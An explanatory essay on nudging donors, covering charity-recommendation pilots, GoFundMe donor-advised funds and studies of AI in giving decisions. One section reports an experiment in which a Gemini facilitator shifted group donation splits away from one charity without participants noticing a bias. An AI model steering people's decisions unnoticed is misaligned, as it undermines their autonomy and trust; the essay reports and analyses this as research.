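Suggesting other charities after a donor has paid leaves the original gift intact. In late 2023, ideas42 and Charity Navigator tested such suggestions with people who had just donated through Charity Navigator's site. Each person received an email suggesting smaller nonprofits in the field they had supported, and half of the emails offered to match a further gift. The aim was to help organisations that lack the money to advertise.

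ideas42 reports that the emails without a match got more clicks, while those with a match brought in more donations and larger ones. Contributions to the recommended nonprofits rose by more than 20%, according to the *Donation Boost Partner Pitch*, a document that ideas42 wrote to recruit other platforms. It gives neither the number of donors nor the comparison behind the 20%, so the figure is hard to assess. The supporting laboratory tests asked people about hypothetical gifts.

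A second pilot in 2024 moved the suggestion earlier. People in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi saw pop-ups for local, underfunded nonprofits while browsing the site. ideas42 reports that donations to these nonprofits rose by 165%, the average gift by 65% and total dollars by 253%. These figures are inconsistent if the first is a count of gifts, because 2.65 times as many gifts, each 1.65 times as large, would raise the total by 337%. Large percentages are also easy to reach from a low base, since a nonprofit that goes from two gifts a month through the site to five has gained 150%.

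Charity Navigator has since built these recommendations into its site, according to ideas42's *Closing the Funding Gap in Philanthropy*. Neither pilot shows whether the extra money was new or would otherwise have gone to other charities later in the season.

The designer's values are easy to identify here because the team published its selection criteria. According to ideas42's *3 Tips for Making It Easier to Choose a Charity*, the nonprofits in the 2023 test had revenue below $2 million, had founders who were Black, Indigenous or people of colour, served those communities, and held three or four stars from Charity Navigator. Some donors would endorse all these criteria, and others would object to one or two. In the 2024 pop-ups, wording about why the organisations deserved support worked best, which suggests that donors respond to a reason. Showing the selection criteria with each suggestion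 would let donors decide whether they agreed with the reason.

The same article recommends suggesting three to five organisations without waiting for perfect criteria. That is sensible for a charity site with 1.5 million nonprofits to choose from. Donors then see a tiny selection, as they do in a feed, but it is chosen by people who have at least considered which organisations deserve attention.

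### Setting the budget first

Planning can also let donors decide how much to give separately from whom to give it to. GoFundMe launched Giving Funds for this purpose in June 2025. Each is a donor-advised fund, an account where donors set aside money for charity and later recommend which organisations should get it. According to GoFundMe's *Giving Funds* page, donors add money monthly, yearly or at will, choose an investment portfolio for it, and then give. They can claim a tax deduction as soon as they pay in, as CharityWatch's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly of GoFundMe’s New Giving Fund* (2025) explains. The funds have no management fee or minimum balance.

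Suppose Tom pays in $20 a month. When the dog appears in his feed, he can see that giving it $20 would leave $220 of the year's $240 for everything else. Budgeting probably increases displacement, since gifts now come out of a fixed sum, but it also shows the displacement to the donor, who is best placed to judge it.

During the delay, charities can't spend the money. American donor-advised funds hold more than $250 billion, most of it undistributed, according to The NonProfit Times' *GoFundMe Launches DAF Platform For Everyday Donors*. GoFundMe hopes its users will treat the accounts as an everyday tool and pay the money out sooner. The accounts also make grants only to nonprofits, not to individuals' campaigns, so Tom couldn't use his fund to help the family behind on its rent. A donor who moves all their giving into such an account, perhaps without meaning to, stops giving to individuals'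 campaigns, which are a large part of what crowdfunding is for.

There is no good evidence that the delay changes where money goes. Chugunova, Nicklisch and Schnapp (2025), in *The impact of timing and type of donation decision on charitable giving*, ran an online experiment in which people decided on a gift either before or after they worked for the money. Timing affected neither how many people gave nor how much. More people gave, and gave more, when they pledged a share of their future income instead of a fixed amount. The experiment didn't test the choice between causes, so it doesn't show whether Tom would pick the hospice if he chose in December. A site could test this by randomly assigning some account holders to choose a recipient when they pay in and others a month later, then asking both groups at the end of the year how they felt about their choices.

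A delay also helps only if donors use it to consult something better than the feed. North State Journal's *GoFundMe refurbishing little-known financial tool in bid to supercharge everyday giving* (2025) reports that Tim Cadogan, GoFundMe's chief executive, believes the company is well placed to nudge account holders with targeted spotlights on charities. If GoFundMe chooses those spotlights by clicks or recent donations, Tom will still be choosing from a ranked list after setting his money aside.

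### Deciding with an AI in the room

Software can also join the discussion about where money should go. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final payout.

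The larger of two studies compared three kinds of discussion across 225 groups. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly summarised what people had said. In another, the same model followed a list of common problems in group discussion and stepped in, for example, when people agreed without giving reasons. The third had no facilitator.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. There was little room for improvement, since the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 after its discussion. Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because it seemed to include everyone. But in the transcripts, the imbalance between talkative and quiet members stayed about the same, and people sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator present (14 per round instead of 15).

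The facilitators did affect where the money went, although nobody had told them to disfavour any charity. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. From reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the model often restated one person's unusual proposal, which made it look more official and gave the others a number to start from.

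This part of the analysis was exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators, some differences would arise by chance. The shifts for the Global Fund for Women are unlikely to be among them (p < 0.001), but it is less clear that those shifts were harmful. A facilitator that makes people explain themselves might bring them closer to their considered preferences, and the fund's lower share could be the result. But participants also had a reason to compromise, because agreement gave their group more influence, and the researchers didn't ask later whether participants still stood by the split. The experiment does show that a facilitator people liked and trusted could change where real money went without their noticing a bias.

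One person asking a chatbot for advice has no other group members to disagree. In 2024, Giving Compass, an organisation that helps donors find nonprofits, randomly assigned 291 American donors to use its AI guide or an alternative. It says the research shows how AI can bring more support to small nonprofits, and argues that existing search tools favour familiar brands. But Giving Compass was evaluating its own guide. The guide was also designed to surface small nonprofits, so the results are weak evidence of what a general-purpose chatbot would suggest.

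The opposite may be true of a general chatbot, because language models learn from text, and people have written far more about the Red Cross than about a hospice in one town. When asked a vague question, a model may name famous charities, as a list sorted by past donations would. Neither experiment measured this, but researchers could by asking several chatbots the same question thousands of times, with and without details of the donor's values, and recording the size of each charity they name. If the answers barely change when the donor mentions a mother who died in hospice care, the chatbot is recommending what is well known. If a small rewording changes them completely, even though the donor's values are the same, the advice is no better a guide to what the donor wants.
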